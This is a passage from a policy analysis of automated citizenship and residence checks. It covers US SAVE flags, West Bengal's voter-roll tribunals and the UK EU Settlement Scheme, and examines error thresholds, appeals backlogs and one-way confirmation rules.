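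Officials can write to people and ask for papers before acting, but a failure to reply is weak evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of non-citizens and 20 per cent of citizens don't reply. A missing reply then raises the probability that someone is a non-citizen from 49 to 79 per cent, which is still too low to justify acting if harming a citizen is ten times as bad as failing to act against a non-citizen. Utah wrote to 486 voters whose citizenship it could not verify and received only 52 replies. The later audit counted no more than 52 non-citizens on the whole roll, so most of those who didn't reply were presumably citizens.

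The same reasoning applies to matching records. Joining two records only when they are at least 95 per cent likely to match makes sense if a false match is 19 times as bad as a missed one. That may suit a census but not a citizenship check. If a missed match were ten times as bad as a false one, the program should join any pair that is more than 9 per cent likely to match. It would then accept the earlier pair, in which the certificate had "Chalimuddin" and the roll had "Solimuddin", because that pair had a 40 per cent chance of being a match. The lower threshold would also let more impostors through.

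The formula cannot determine the ratio, so someone has to decide how bad it is to treat a citizen as a foreigner. A government that sets a threshold has made that decision, even if it does not publish the ratio.

### How much error is tolerable?

One view, close to Rosemary Jenks's, is that a small error rate is acceptable as long as officials can correct the mistakes. That is reasonable if the person finds out in time and officials do make the correction. Medicaid's matching rules come close to meeting these conditions. When a match fails, the state must first check its own records for typing errors. If it finds none, the applicant has 90 days to provide proof and stays insured in the meantime, according to *Citizenship Documentation Requirement* (2009), a letter from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to state health officials.

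Texas did not meet them. Its licensing agency already held proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters, but the secretary of state's office did not ask the agency to check the list until 4 May 2026, more than six months after announcing the results, as The Fulcrum reports. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) describes a July order for counties to reinstate at once anyone they had removed despite such proof. A citizen removed during the winter could have missed the March primary. Agencies have left checks unfinished before. The Texas Civil Rights Project (2026) cites a finding by Congress's auditors that, from 2012 to 2016, most agencies that SAVE prompted to carry out further checks did not complete them.

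Sometimes a correction comes too late to undo the harm. CBPP describes a mother of two in Maine, born in Florida, who lost her health insurance when the state began demanding documents. She was living in a domestic violence shelter, and Florida never sent her birth certificate. She got her insurance back only after Maine adopted the electronic match, when she was eight months pregnant.

Other critics say the tolerable error rate should depend on what happens to the people flagged. Travis County told DHS that SAVE's error rate was "wholly unacceptable when the impact is possible exclusion from the voter rolls", The Washington Times reports. Protect Democracy argues that removing voters requires the highest level of confidence, and EPIC makes a similar argument about housing benefits, since a wrong result could make someone lose their home. This is the same reasoning as the cost threshold,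 and it explains why a program can be accurate enough for choosing which files a clerk should read but not for removing anyone from a register.

The consequences of a flag can change after officials have set the accuracy standard, as when SAVE's flags reached criminal investigators and West Bengal tied welfare to its voter roll. A check that is accurate enough for sending a letter is not accurate enough for making an arrest. The standard therefore has to match the harshest use that any office makes of the flag, unless the law stops other offices from using it.

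A stricter view is that no error rate justifies letting software take away someone's status. The arithmetic gives this view some support. If making someone stateless is 1,000 times as bad as missing a non-citizen, the evidence must make it 99.9 per cent certain that the person is a non-citizen, and SAVE's flags are right at most 78 per cent of the time. Even at SAVE's low estimated wrong-flag rate, checking the 367 million voters in the third phase of India's revision would wrongly flag about 16,000 citizens.

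But people make mistakes too, as Rahim Ali's tribunal did, and an officer who signs 4,000 notices a day adds little to the program's decisions. If software made fewer errors than a tribunal, banning it for the sake of accuracy would leave more citizens excluded. The better argument for the ban is that a person who listens may learn something the program cannot record, for example that Noor is a grandson's name. Software also applies a faulty rule to every case, while ten tribunals may reach different decisions. These reasons seem strong enough to justify the ban for final decisions about nationality, provided that people get a real hearing before a human.

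Every cautious policy also lets some non-citizens through. In the 10-million-person example, a government that never acted on a flag alone would leave 95,000 flagged non-citizens in place until officials investigated their cases. Some might vote in a close local election, and a wrongly issued passport could help the holder's children claim citizenship. Jenks argues that the United States needs a system that can tell citizens from non-citizens, if only for voting.

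The available evidence suggests that unlawful voting does little harm. The conservative Heritage Foundation's database lists just under 100 non-citizens convicted of illegally voting or registering since 1982, though convictions will miss many cases. Wrongful acceptances, like wrongful rejections, can also be corrected, because officials can reopen a case when they find evidence. But lenient checks might attract more false claims. If the proportion of non-citizens among those checked rose from 1 to 10 per cent, a flagged person would be much more likely to be a non-citizen, and a threshold based on the old proportion would be too cautious.

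### The limits that governments have set

Medicaid sets a ceiling of 3 per cent on a state's monthly rate of unresolved citizenship matches, averaged over a year. A state that exceeds it has to change its procedures and repay some federal money. A case counts only if the applicant neither resolved the mismatch nor provided proof, and Medicaid or the related children's programme paid for their care. The ceiling therefore limits spending on people who have not proved their citizenship, but the letter sets no equivalent limit on the number of citizens who lose their insurance.

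*Medicaid Program and Childrens Health Insurance Program* (2010) describes an older 3 per cent threshold for improper Medicaid payments in general. States traditionally measure these payments by reviewing a statistically reliable sample of cases. The 97 per cent target for SAVE covers only manual checks. No government discussed here appears to have set a limit on the share of citizens its checks may wrongly flag or exclude.

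Borrowing the 3 per cent figure would help only if it were clear what it is a percentage of. If it limited the share of voters who are wrongly flagged, SAVE could wrongly flag nearly 1.5 million of 49.5 million voters and still comply. If it limited the share of flags that are wrong, only about 300 of every 10,000 flags could be wrong, and SAVE already far exceeds that.

### Testing before use

To measure the wrong-flag rate, auditors need a random sample of people whose citizenship they have established without using the program. If the program flags none of *n* citizens, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it wrongly flags fewer than one citizen in 2,000 would therefore take a sample of about 6,000 with no wrong flags. Passport holders are easy to recruit, but most have good records, so the sample must also include people with few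 papers, whose citizenship auditors may need to establish through interviews and local registers.

The same sample would provide almost no evidence of how well the program detects non-citizens, because at Utah's rate, 6,000 voters would probably include none. Auditors would have to test detection separately on people they know to be foreign nationals.

They should also report unresolved flags separately instead of counting them as correct. According to the Texas Tribune, Governor Greg Abbott announced that Texas had removed 6,500 non-citizens from its voter rolls before 2024, but the state had removed only 581 people as non-citizens. The others had not answered a notice.

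The rate of wrong flags can be much higher for one group than the average. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* reports that in December 2025 secretaries of state warned DHS that SAVE might misidentify older people, naturalised citizens and married women who had changed their names. If one voter in ten were naturalised and all the wrong flags fell on them, their wrong-flag rate would be ten times the average. A group that makes up 5 per cent of a 6,000-person sample has only 300 members, and finding no wrong flags among 300 people shows only that the group's rate is below 1 per cent. Auditors would need a separate, larger sample for each group they have reason to worry about.

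Test results also go out of date. Of the 578 Texans who proved to be citizens, 506 were cleared because USCIS had added passport data after the state's first search. Nominally the same system gave different results for the same voters. This change helped, but a new data source could just as easily add thousands of old immigration records. Auditors can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it whenever the data, the rules or the population changes.

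Finally, officials should decide in advance what test result would lead them not to proceed. If they think that harming a citizen is ten times as bad as missing a non-citizen, no more than 9 per cent of the flags they act on may be wrong. Before releasing any list, they could investigate 200 randomly chosen flags and go ahead only if ten or fewer belong to citizens. If 9 per cent of all the flags were wrong, the chance of finding so few would be less than one in twenty.

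Texas would have failed this test, since a 21 per cent share means about 42 citizens in 200. Alabama would have failed too. It made 3,251 voter registrations inactive before the 2024 election and later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of those people were eligible, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*. The rule should count unresolved cases as citizens. Non-citizens could then block a list by ignoring letters, so investigators would have to search the government's own records instead of waiting for replies. In Texas, that would have meant asking the licensing agency before the list went to the counties.

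## What would review and appeal have to provide, and could they keep up?

Even a list that passes a test before release will contain some citizens, and they need a way to correct the mistake. West Bengal set up tribunals to hear such appeals in spring 2026, after judges removed 2,716,393 people from the voter roll in cases that mostly began with a software flag. By late September the tribunals had decided 126,194 of 3.8 million appeals. They rule only on who belongs on the roll, so losing an appeal does not make anyone stateless.

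### Nineteen tribunals and 3.8 million appeals

On 10 March, the Supreme Court ordered the tribunals to be set up. Nineteen retired judges began hearing appeals in Kolkata on 13 April, ten days before voting started. Voters had 15 days to appeal after being removed from the roll, according to The Wire.

The court also ruled that people with pending appeals could vote only if a tribunal restored their names a couple of days before polling in their area. The tribunals had restored 1,607 names by the last day of voting, according to a news report cited in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Bose, 2026). Prasenjit Bose chairs the West Bengal Congress party's committee on the revision, so his petition is one side's case, but it reproduces the court's orders at length.

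In August a lawyer for the petitioners told the Supreme Court that about 700,000 appeals came from people trying to get back on the roll, and some 3.1 million sought to remove someone else. In September the Election Commission instead reported 2,221,118 appeals by excluded voters and 1,610,311 against people on the roll, according to *SIR did not affect electoral results* (Roy, 2026). The Commission's figures are probably better because it holds the files, and the same lawyer was using its figures by November.

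The Wire had calculated from the lawyer's figure that three-quarters of the people removed never went to a tribunal. The new split changes that picture. If all 2.2 million appeals came from different people whom the judges had removed, about 82 per cent of that group appealed and 495,000 did not. The number who did not appeal would be higher if some people filed twice, or if people removed at earlier stages also appealed.

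Roy (2026) reports in *West Bengal SIR appeals against voter inclusions filed by State CEO's office* that, according to the Commission, officers of the state's chief electoral officer had filed the appeals against inclusions without bringing them to the Commission. The judges had cleared about 3.3 million flagged voters, so there was roughly one such appeal for every two people cleared.

The published totals also differ because they come from different dates.

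| Count | Appeals filed | Decided | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 3,810,620 | 82,782 | 3,727,838 |
| Affidavit reported on 18 September | 3,820,683 | 102,231 | 3,718,452 |
| Affidavit reported on 27 September | 3,831,429 | 126,194 | 3,705,235 |

*West Bengal SIR* (Chatterjee, 2026) attributes the August count to an official reply to a right-to-information request. The middle count comes from The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). A much lower total of 2.5 million, from May, covers only 12 of the 19 tribunals.

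### How long the queue is

The Wire divided the 82,782 decisions by the 150 days since the Supreme Court's order and got 552 a day. At that pace, with only 700,000 voters seeking restoration, the last of them would wait about three years.

That estimate needs two corrections. The tribunals did not start until 13 April, so they averaged about 714 decisions a day over the 116 days to 7 August. They then decided another 43,412 cases by 27 September, or about 850 a day. But the Commission counted three times as many restoration appeals as the lawyer did.

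| Decisions a day | Years to clear 617,000 restoration appeals (August figure) | Years to clear 2.1 million (Commission's figure) | Years to clear all 3.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 714 | 2.4 | 8 | 14 |
| 850 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The first two columns of years assume that every decision so far went to an excluded voter and that the tribunals now hear nothing else. The second assumption became realistic on 23 November 2026, when the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters first. Appeals against inclusions could wait because they did "not involve any urgency" (order quoted in Roy, *West Bengal SIR*). The court also told the Commission to add tribunals and find more convenient premises in Kolkata. Voters in Kolkata's municipal area go first because local elections are approaching, and officials had a week to identify their appeals (Webindia123's *WB SIR :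 SC directs tribunals to prioritise appeals of deleted voters* (2026)).

The order roughly halves the work, but the rest would still take seven years, which is far too long. In September the Commission had proposed 42 tribunals (Hindustan Times' *3.7 million SIR appeals pending in Bengal; ECI proposes 42 election tribunals* (2026)). If each worked at the recent pace, they would need a little over three years to clear the restoration appeals, and clearing them in one year would take about 130 tribunals.

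The existing judges can hardly go much faster. At 850 decisions a day, each tribunal decides about 45, which allows eleven minutes per case if the judge sits for eight hours every day. Progress is also uneven. Murshidabad had 748,216 appeals, more than any other district, and the tribunals had decided 595 of them. The joint tribunal for the two Kolkata districts stopped work when its head resigned, according to The Federal's *Bengal SIR fiasco continues as tribunals clear just 0.26 pc*.

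### Nine wins in ten

Of the 82,782 appeals decided by 7 August, 75,443 (91 per cent) ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it. In November a lawyer for the petitioners put the share decided in the voter's favour at around 93 per cent.

The Wire points out that not all of the 75,443 can be counted as restorations. The official table mixes both kinds of appeal, so it counts a voter as "included" whether they won back their place or a tribunal dismissed an official's attempt to remove them. Only the first result shows that a judge had wrongly removed someone.

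It would be a mistake to conclude that 91 per cent of the 2.7 million people removed belong on the roll. The tribunals have decided only about 3 per cent of the appeals, and nobody chose those at random. Some may have come first because they were easy. The rate has also moved a great deal, since the tribunals had granted only 61 per cent of the appeals they had closed by mid-May. (The outcome of about a fifth was unclear. Without those, it was 76 per cent.)

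The figure is an even weaker guide to mistakes among people who never appealed. People with a passport and a lawyer are more likely to appeal than people with neither, and more likely to win. People who know they are not citizens have good reason not to appeal. Both patterns would make the true share of mistakes among non-appellants lower than 91 per cent. But others who do not appeal, such as a widow who cannot read the notice, may be citizens, and the number of such people is unknown.

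Some places probably have many of them. In the Lalgola constituency, judges removed 55,420 people, but The Wire found only 7,615 appeals of any kind, so fewer than one in seven of those removed can have appealed. Across the twenty constituencies with the fewest appeals per person removed, at most 18 per cent of those removed can have appealed.

A random sample of people who did not appeal would give a far better estimate of how many of them were wrongly removed than any appeal success rate. If investigators visited 400 such people, chosen at random, and established each one's status, they would know the share wrongly removed to within about five percentage points.

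### What a human check adds

The judges who first decided the cases flagged by the software cleared about 55 per cent of the 6 million people before them. But when tribunals reviewed some of the other cases, they seem to have reversed most of those decisions.

Haste is the obvious explanation. According to the Supreme Court's orders, judges had decided about 1.02 million cases by 10 March and 4.66 million by 31 March. If all of the roughly 700 judges worked every day between those dates, each decided about 250 cases a day, or one every two and a half minutes in a ten-hour day. A judge could compare two spellings in that time but could not hear why they differ. Britain's target for revoking driving licences put similar pressure on Home Office staff, because clearing people did not count towards it.

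Another possibility is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. A judge who sees the label "logical discrepancy" before opening the file may look first for evidence that confirms it. The West Bengal figures cannot be used to distinguish the effect of automation bias from that of haste, because the judges saw only flagged cases and spent little time on nearly all of them.

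An experiment could test whether an automated flag makes reviewers more likely to reject citizens. Officials could take 800 voters whose citizenship they had already confirmed and whose records contained harmless mismatches. Half the files would carry the flag and half would show only the records, and reviewers would not know which cases were tests. If reviewers wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the flagged files and 10 per cent of the others, the gap would be about four times what chance alone would typically produce. Repeating the test with more time per file would show how much haste contributes to the errors.

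Incentives can have the same effect as bias, because removal is the safer choice for a reviewer in a doubtful case. Officials may appeal when a reviewer clears a non-citizen, as they did with about half the clearances in West Bengal, but a reviewer who wrongly removes a citizen hears of it only if the citizen manages to appeal.

Even a careful reviewer adds little without new information. Home Office staff read each person's file and still had some licences wrongly revoked, because they were relying on the same faulty database. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of citizens. Only 1 per cent of citizens fail both reviews if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but nearly 10 per cent do if both rely on the same misread page.

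### What an appeal has to provide

Several voters who went to the Supreme Court in October said judges had excluded them over logical discrepancies without notice or a reasoned order (Jain, 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*). An official should therefore give each person notice before any decision, with a copy of the two records that disagree. The person should also get a receipt for whatever they hand in. The Supreme Court ordered receipts in January, but Bose alleges that several hearing centres did not give them.

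People also need to keep their status until the appeal ends, which lawyers call *suspensive effect*. In West Bengal, officials challenged the inclusion of 1.6 million people, who stayed on the roll and could vote, but the 2.2 million who challenged their own removal could not vote. They cannot get those votes back. When an opposition politician asked for fresh elections in 31 constituencies, the Commission answered that faults in the roll are not a ground for overturning a result.

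The protection has to cover everything that depends on the list. In West Bengal, removed voters keep their welfare payments only if they appeal, so missing the 15-day deadline can mean losing them. In November a lawyer told the Supreme Court that some excluded voters were having trouble getting rations. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the case concerned only the electoral rolls, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*.

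A deadline of this kind is also the best argument for reviewing removals without requiring people to apply. Officials could group the removals by the rule that triggered each flag and have a tribunal examine a random sample from each group, including people who never appealed. If nearly everyone in a sample of people removed because a father's name had two spellings turned out to be eligible, officials could restore the whole group at once. This would help people in Lalgola who will never appeal and shorten the queue for everyone else.

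Free legal help could make a large difference, judging by the reported gap between Windrush claimants with and without lawyers. When the Supreme Court upheld Bihar's revision, it counted the legal volunteers who helped voters there as one of the safeguards. Bose says West Bengal's tribunals offer poor appellants no comparable help, and that the online form doesn't allow attachments. The tribunals sit only in Kolkata, far from Murshidabad and Malda, the districts with the most appeals.

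Appellants appeared before a tribunal in under 2 per cent of the first 6,581 decisions, 98 of them online and 21 in person, according to Indian Express figures quoted in Bose's petition. Many may have won on paper without needing to appear. But someone with no papers must be able to call witnesses who know the family, as the Dominican law allowed when it accepted sworn statements from midwives and neighbours about where a person was born. Missouri's clerks cleared people partly because they recognised their names, which no federal database could have done.

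Reasons matter to the tribunal as well as to the voter. In March the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court reported complaints that judges had rejected people without giving reasons. The Supreme Court asked the tribunals to search the full records for the reasons and give them to the parties. If there are none, the tribunal has to decide the case from the beginning. Two sentences from the first judge, naming the record that failed the check and the document that did not explain the failure, would save the tribunal some of those eleven minutes.

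A successful appeal should also correct the record that caused the problem. A tribunal can put someone back on today's roll, but if their digitised 2002 entry stays wrong, the next comparison can flag them again, along with any children who trace themselves to the same entry. Similarly, Kenya's double registration lasted for years because nobody removed the citizens from the refugee database.

Compensation comes last because it repairs the least. It can replace a tailor's lost day of pay or a family's missed benefits, but not a missed vote. A small fixed payment with every successful appeal would avoid the long arguments over evidence seen in the Windrush Compensation Scheme, and would make the office that issues the flags pay something for each mistake.

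### How many flags reviewers can handle

None of this works if flags arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. A monthly cap on the flags officials issue would prevent that. It would have to be low enough for reviewers to decide each case at a proper pace, including the appeals that follow.

If a proper decision takes half an hour and a reviewer has 120 hours a month for them, one reviewer can decide 240 cases a month and 700 reviewers can decide 168,000. At that rate, West Bengal's 6 million cases would have taken 700 reviewers three years instead of about six weeks.

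Appeals are a tighter limit. Officials and voters together filed about 64 appeals for every 100 cases the judges decided. The 19 tribunals have recently decided some 26,000 appeals a month, so they could keep up with only about 40,000 first decisions a month. Slower and better first decisions would probably lead to fewer appeals, so the tribunals could keep up with more first decisions.

Officials who cannot review every flagged case have to choose which ones to review, and some flags are much weaker than others. The Commission told the Supreme Court that 206,056 people were named as a parent by six or more voters, 8,682 by ten or more, and 50 by twenty or more. Starting with those 50 would have covered the most suspicious claims and spared nearly every large family a review.

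If undecided cases exceed, say, three months of work, the rule should also require the software to stop producing notices until the backlog shrinks, and no office should hold an undecided flag against anyone.

### Cost, delay and fraud

Spending half an hour on each person would be expensive, but quick checks are expensive too, and voters bear much of the cost. One Kolkata tailor spent about ₹1,000 on his hearing, not counting lost pay. If travel, photocopies and lost wages cost each of the 6 million people whose cases went to the judges ₹500, the total would be ₹3 billion. The Commission also has to pay for the tribunals that are now redoing some of the judges' work.

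A stronger objection is that if people keep their status until a decision, a non-citizen can stay on the roll for years by appealing, and a seven-year queue would make that tempting. Under the present rule, however, citizens bear all the harm from the delay, and the government has little reason to shorten it. If people kept their status during appeals, a government worried about non-citizens voting would want more tribunals and fewer flags based on weak evidence. Tribunals could also hear the cases with the strongest evidence of foreign nationality first, so that the people most likely to lose would wait the least.

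Witnesses may lie for a neighbour or for money, but documents can be abused too. Impostors in Assam used genuine papers to claim other people's ancestors. A tribunal can ask for two or more witnesses from different households and question them separately, and officials can look for witnesses who have vouched for dozens of strangers. In West Bengal's first 82,782 decisions, at most 7,339 excluded voters lost their appeals, so hopeless appeals were not yet common among the cases the tribunals had reached. That could change if appealing became an easy way to gain time, which is another reason to keep the queue short.

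## Can automation be limited to confirming citizenship?

The surest way to keep the queue short is to stop software from adding people to it. Under *one-way automation*, a program may confirm that someone is a citizen but may not flag anyone as a possible foreigner. A person whose records match has nothing more to prove. If the program finds no match, an official considers the case afresh, without counting the failed search against the person.

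A matching birth record is good evidence of where someone was born, while a missing one may mean only that a clerk misspelled a name. An automated check could therefore be allowed to confirm citizenship but not to deny it. Medicaid's citizenship check came close to this rule, although it protected people without a match for only 90 days.

The EU Settlement Scheme in Britain is a much larger example, although it confirms residence, not citizenship. Nearly all its applicants are citizens of other countries, so a refusal puts their right to live in Britain at risk but does not make them stateless.

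### How the British check works

EU citizens living in Britain had to apply for a new immigration status when the country left the EU. Those with five years' continuous residence could get settled status, which is permanent. Those with less got pre-settled status, which lasts five years. The Home Office's *Response to the Independent Monitoring Authority for the Citizens' Rights Agreements report* lists 4.5 million people with settled status and 1.3 million with pre-settled status in March 2026.

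The association of immigration lawyers set out the steps of the residence check in 2019, in ILPA's *Briefing on Issues with the Automated Residency Checks*:

1. Applicants give their name, any former names, their birth date and, if they wish, their National Insurance number, which identifies them in tax and benefit records.
2. The tax authority counts each month with a payroll record as a month of residence. A self-employed person's tax return counts for the whole year.
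3. If that shows less than five years, the benefits department adds its own records. A state pension is enough by itself. Jobseeker's Allowance counts month by month, but for most other benefits an eleven-month claim counts as one month.
4. The combined result goes to the Home Office.

The caseworker sees which months the records cover, but not the applicant's employer, income or benefits, according to the Home Office's *Policy equality statement* (2020). If the check finds five years of residence, the applicant needs no other evidence of it. If it finds less, the applicant can accept pre-settled status or upload documents to prove a longer stay. If it finds nothing, a caseworker asks for documents. In *EU Settlement Scheme*, its guidance on the check, the Home Office promises that an application "will not be refused solely based on this automated check".

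### How many people it confirmed

The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme Public Beta Testing Phase Report* (2019) describes a large public trial in early 2019 in which 88 per cent of applicants gave their National Insurance number, and 73 per cent of the adults whose cases were decided needed no further evidence of residence. The 73 per cent includes people who already held a permanent status and did not have to prove residence. They made up about 13 per cent of decisions, so tax and benefit records were probably enough to prove residence for about 60 per cent of applicants.

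Some of those people accepted a lesser status than they were entitled to. By April 2019 the Home Office had reviewed 111 grants of pre-settled status at the applicants' request and changed 99 of them to settled status. The vast majority of the 99 had accepted the computer's lower figure for their residence when they applied, and proved their five years only afterwards. People who ask for a review are likely to have a strong case, so the true error rate among the roughly 58,000 pre-settled grants in the trial was surely much lower. But the check still influenced the outcome without refusing anyone, because it made an incomplete record easy to accept. The Home Office later redesigned the page to make the choice clearer.

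The check was more likely to find too little evidence, or none, for some groups than for others. It leaves out Child Benefit and tax credits, which women are more likely to receive. Disabled people are less likely to have a payroll record, and the benefits many of them receive count for fewer months than Jobseeker's Allowance. The check can also miss people whose employer spelled their name differently or never registered them for tax, and people who were dependants on someone else's benefit claim.

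*The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme* (Juverdeanu and Yong, 2026) argues that the check particularly disadvantages migrant women in low-paid, irregular work, because they are more likely to interrupt their jobs to care for others. Refusal figures do not show women losing out overall. By the end of 2020, the Home Office had refused 0.8 per cent of women and 1.0 per cent of men, according to *A further inspection of the EU Settlement Scheme* (Neal, 2022). These figures don't show how many women first had to search for further evidence, such as old bills. When asked how many grants had required further evidence, the Home Office said it could provide the number only at disproportionate cost.

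### When a person takes over

A system that automates only the confirmation of citizenship is no fairer than the officials who handle the unconfirmed cases. Neal, then chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the scheme worked quickly for most people, and by February 2021 it had granted status in 97 per cent of concluded cases. Caseworkers gave applicants more chances to reply than the rules required.

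But a failed match still led indirectly to refusal for some people. Caseworkers said that most refusals on eligibility grounds came after they had repeatedly asked an applicant for evidence and received no answer. Many applicants struggled with English, and the Home Office provided no interpreters. In December 2020 its helpline answered only a third of calls. Two children in one family supplied the same documents to different caseworkers, and one got pre-settled status while the other was refused.

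The Home Office could not give inspectors the reasons for most refusals, and it had not formally analysed them because they were so rare. It also could not report outcomes for people its staff had marked as vulnerable. In *An inspection of the EU Settlement Scheme* (2020), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had earlier asked the Home Office to say what enquiries it would make of other departments for people who could not prove their case. Neal found little sign that caseworkers made any such enquiries.

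Applicants also could not easily find out why a check had failed, because the Home Office does not give reasons. It says that doing so could help identity thieves. The lawyers object that two people with identical records could get different results because of a matching error and never know. ILPA's *Briefing on Automated Residency Checks in the EU Settled Status Scheme* adds that nobody checked by hand whether the system had caused a failure.

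### How the rule changed

In 2020 the Home Office wrote that the checks "can only assist an applicant". In January 2025 it began using the same kind of check to upgrade people from pre-settled to settled status without an application. It had made 87,000 such upgrades by the end of the year, according to its *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026).

On 9 April 2026 the Home Office added another use for automated checks. When tax and benefit records don't show 30 months of residence in the past 60, it still extends the person's pre-settled status for five years, but it now also compares their case with travel records. In a letter to the campaign group the3million, the Home Office (2026) explains that a program runs this comparison every morning and ranks people by how long they seem to have been abroad. Caseworkers check the highest-ranked cases individually and can then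 write to the person, who has 28 days to reply before the Home Office decides whether to remove the status.

Suppose a Polish woman has looked after her children in Leeds since 2021 while her husband worked. She has no payroll record, and the automated check doesn't count her Child Benefit. In 2020, if she had failed the check, she would only have had to upload some letters from the school. Now a failed check leads to a search for evidence that she left the country. If the travel records include her flight to Warsaw but not her return by car, she may have to prove that she came back.

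The government has good reasons for the change. Someone who moved away five years ago may no longer qualify, and the Home Office says it must protect the scheme's integrity. It starts with the longest absences, considers whether removal would be disproportionate, and allows an appeal. Nobody loses status just because their tax records are empty, but the Home Office now uses empty records to select people for further checks, as it would use a flag.

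The Home Office also stopped paying for much of the help available. Its grants to support organisations had helped more than 560,000 vulnerable people since 2019, according to LexisNexis' *Home Office confirms end of EUSS grant funding from 31 March 2026*. The grants ended nine days before the new policy began. The Home Office cited falling application numbers and simpler procedures.

India's voter "mapping", promoted as a way to spare people paperwork, became a source of suspicion within weeks.

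### The people left over

Even if officials keep their promise, confirming most people creates a list of everyone else. Take the earlier example of 10 million people, of whom 1 per cent are non-citizens, and suppose the program never confirms a non-citizen by mistake.

| Citizens confirmed automatically | Citizens left over | Non-citizens left over | Non-citizens among those left over |
|---|---|---|---|
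| 94% | 594,000 | 100,000 | 14% |
| 99% | 99,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,900 | 100,000 | 91% |

As the program improves, it leaves fewer citizens unconfirmed, but each of them looks more suspicious because non-citizens make up a larger share of the unconfirmed group. The size of this effect depends on how many non-citizens there are. At the rate found in Utah, about 260 in 10 million, even the best program in the table would leave an unconfirmed group that was 97 per cent citizens.

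The Settlement Scheme partly guarded against this because the National Insurance number was optional. In the trial, the 12 per cent of applicants who gave no number had to send documents, as did those whose match had failed, so having to send documents did not show that an applicant's match had failed.

### Wrong confirmations

Automation that can only confirm status shifts the risk of error towards accepting people who don't qualify. The Home Office left Child Benefit out of its automated checks for this reason, since parents can go on claiming it after they leave the country. Laura Devine's *EU Settlement Scheme updates*, from a London law firm, warns that inaccurate data could lead to wrongful grants as well as wrongful removals.

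The one-way rule lets officials be strict about what counts as a match, as long as a failed match does the person little harm in practice. In the earlier voter roll example, a certificate that agreed with an entry on all four details was about 99.8 per cent likely to belong to the same person. A program could confirm only such cases and send the "Chalimuddin" certificate, which was 40 per cent likely to match, to a clerk. If 33 million people were confirmed by matches no more certain than the four-detail one, about 56,000 of the matches would be wrong. Many of those people would be citizens linked to a namesake's entry, but some could be impostors, and their children might inherit the mistake. Officials would need to recheck a random sample of confirmations to estimate how many were wrong.

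### People with too little on record

The British check covers only the last seven tax years, so it could not have shown that Paulette Wilson had lived in Britain since 1968. People like her needed the Windrush taskforce, whose caseworkers weighed the evidence in other departments' records. Automation can shorten that work by fetching the records, but a person still has to decide what a gap in them means.

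People with no record at all need a remedy before any check takes place. If hospitals sent each birth straight to the civil register, families would not have to travel to an office to register it, and a later check would have a record to find.

The information a hospital records about a birth matters as much as how it records it. A digital version of the Dominican Republic's pink certificates and separate birth register would have registered every child but marked some of them as foreigners from birth. A safer register would record the date and place of birth and who the parents are, and leave nationality to a procedure that the family can contest.

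Officials can also search existing registers for people they owe something. In the Dominican Republic, for example, comparing the electoral board's list of validated registrations with its identity card records would have shown which people to visit. Such a search can only help the people it finds, as long as officials do not pass on the resulting list.

### Could the law hold automation to one direction?

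Governments often find new uses for linked data. Harris (2019) warned in *Could automated immigration enforcement create “the new Windrush” for EU nationals* that Britain could use tax records to target EU citizens without status. In June 2021 a minister, Foster (2021), said in *Immigration* that the Home Office was working with the tax and benefits departments to write to people on benefits who appeared not to have applied for status. This was helpful, since the deadline was weeks away. But according to Hawkins (2021) of the3million, the benefits department then wrote to some people whom the automated check had already confirmed, saying it did not consider them to have status. She asked why the department could not see a status that its own records had helped to prove.

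The usual response is to limit by law what the data can be used for. Written agreements between the departments already list which records they may share for the scheme. The GDPR also restricts reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, though governments can legislate exceptions. These limits did not prevent the change in April 2026, because only policy had made a failed match harmless. A stronger rule would be an Act barring any office or tribunal from treating a failed match as grounds for suspicion or using it to select people for investigation. Parliament could still repeal the Act, but ministers would have to argue for that in public.

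Another safeguard is to keep the databases separate. The British check does this fairly well, since the tax authority returns a list of months rather than the underlying records. A citizenship check could return even less, just "confirmed" or no answer. SAVE's rapid link to Social Security records shows how weak this separation is without a legal limit.

Officials could also delete records of failed matches. The Home Office does not keep the tax and benefit information used in the check, but the person's status still reflects the result. Anyone looking for people with unproven residence can start with those who have pre-settled status. Deletion works only if unconfirmed people get the same status and document as everyone else once an official has accepted their case.

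Deleting the data can also harm the applicant. Open Rights Group's *EU Settled Status Automated Data Checks* points out that the raw data disappears once the caseworker has the result, which leaves little to examine if the match was wrong. Before deleting its copy of the result, the Home Office could send the applicant one that shows which record did not match. The Home Office's concern about identity theft is reasonable to a degree, but it could send the explanation only to applicants who have proved their identity with a passport or similar document, as the scheme already requires.
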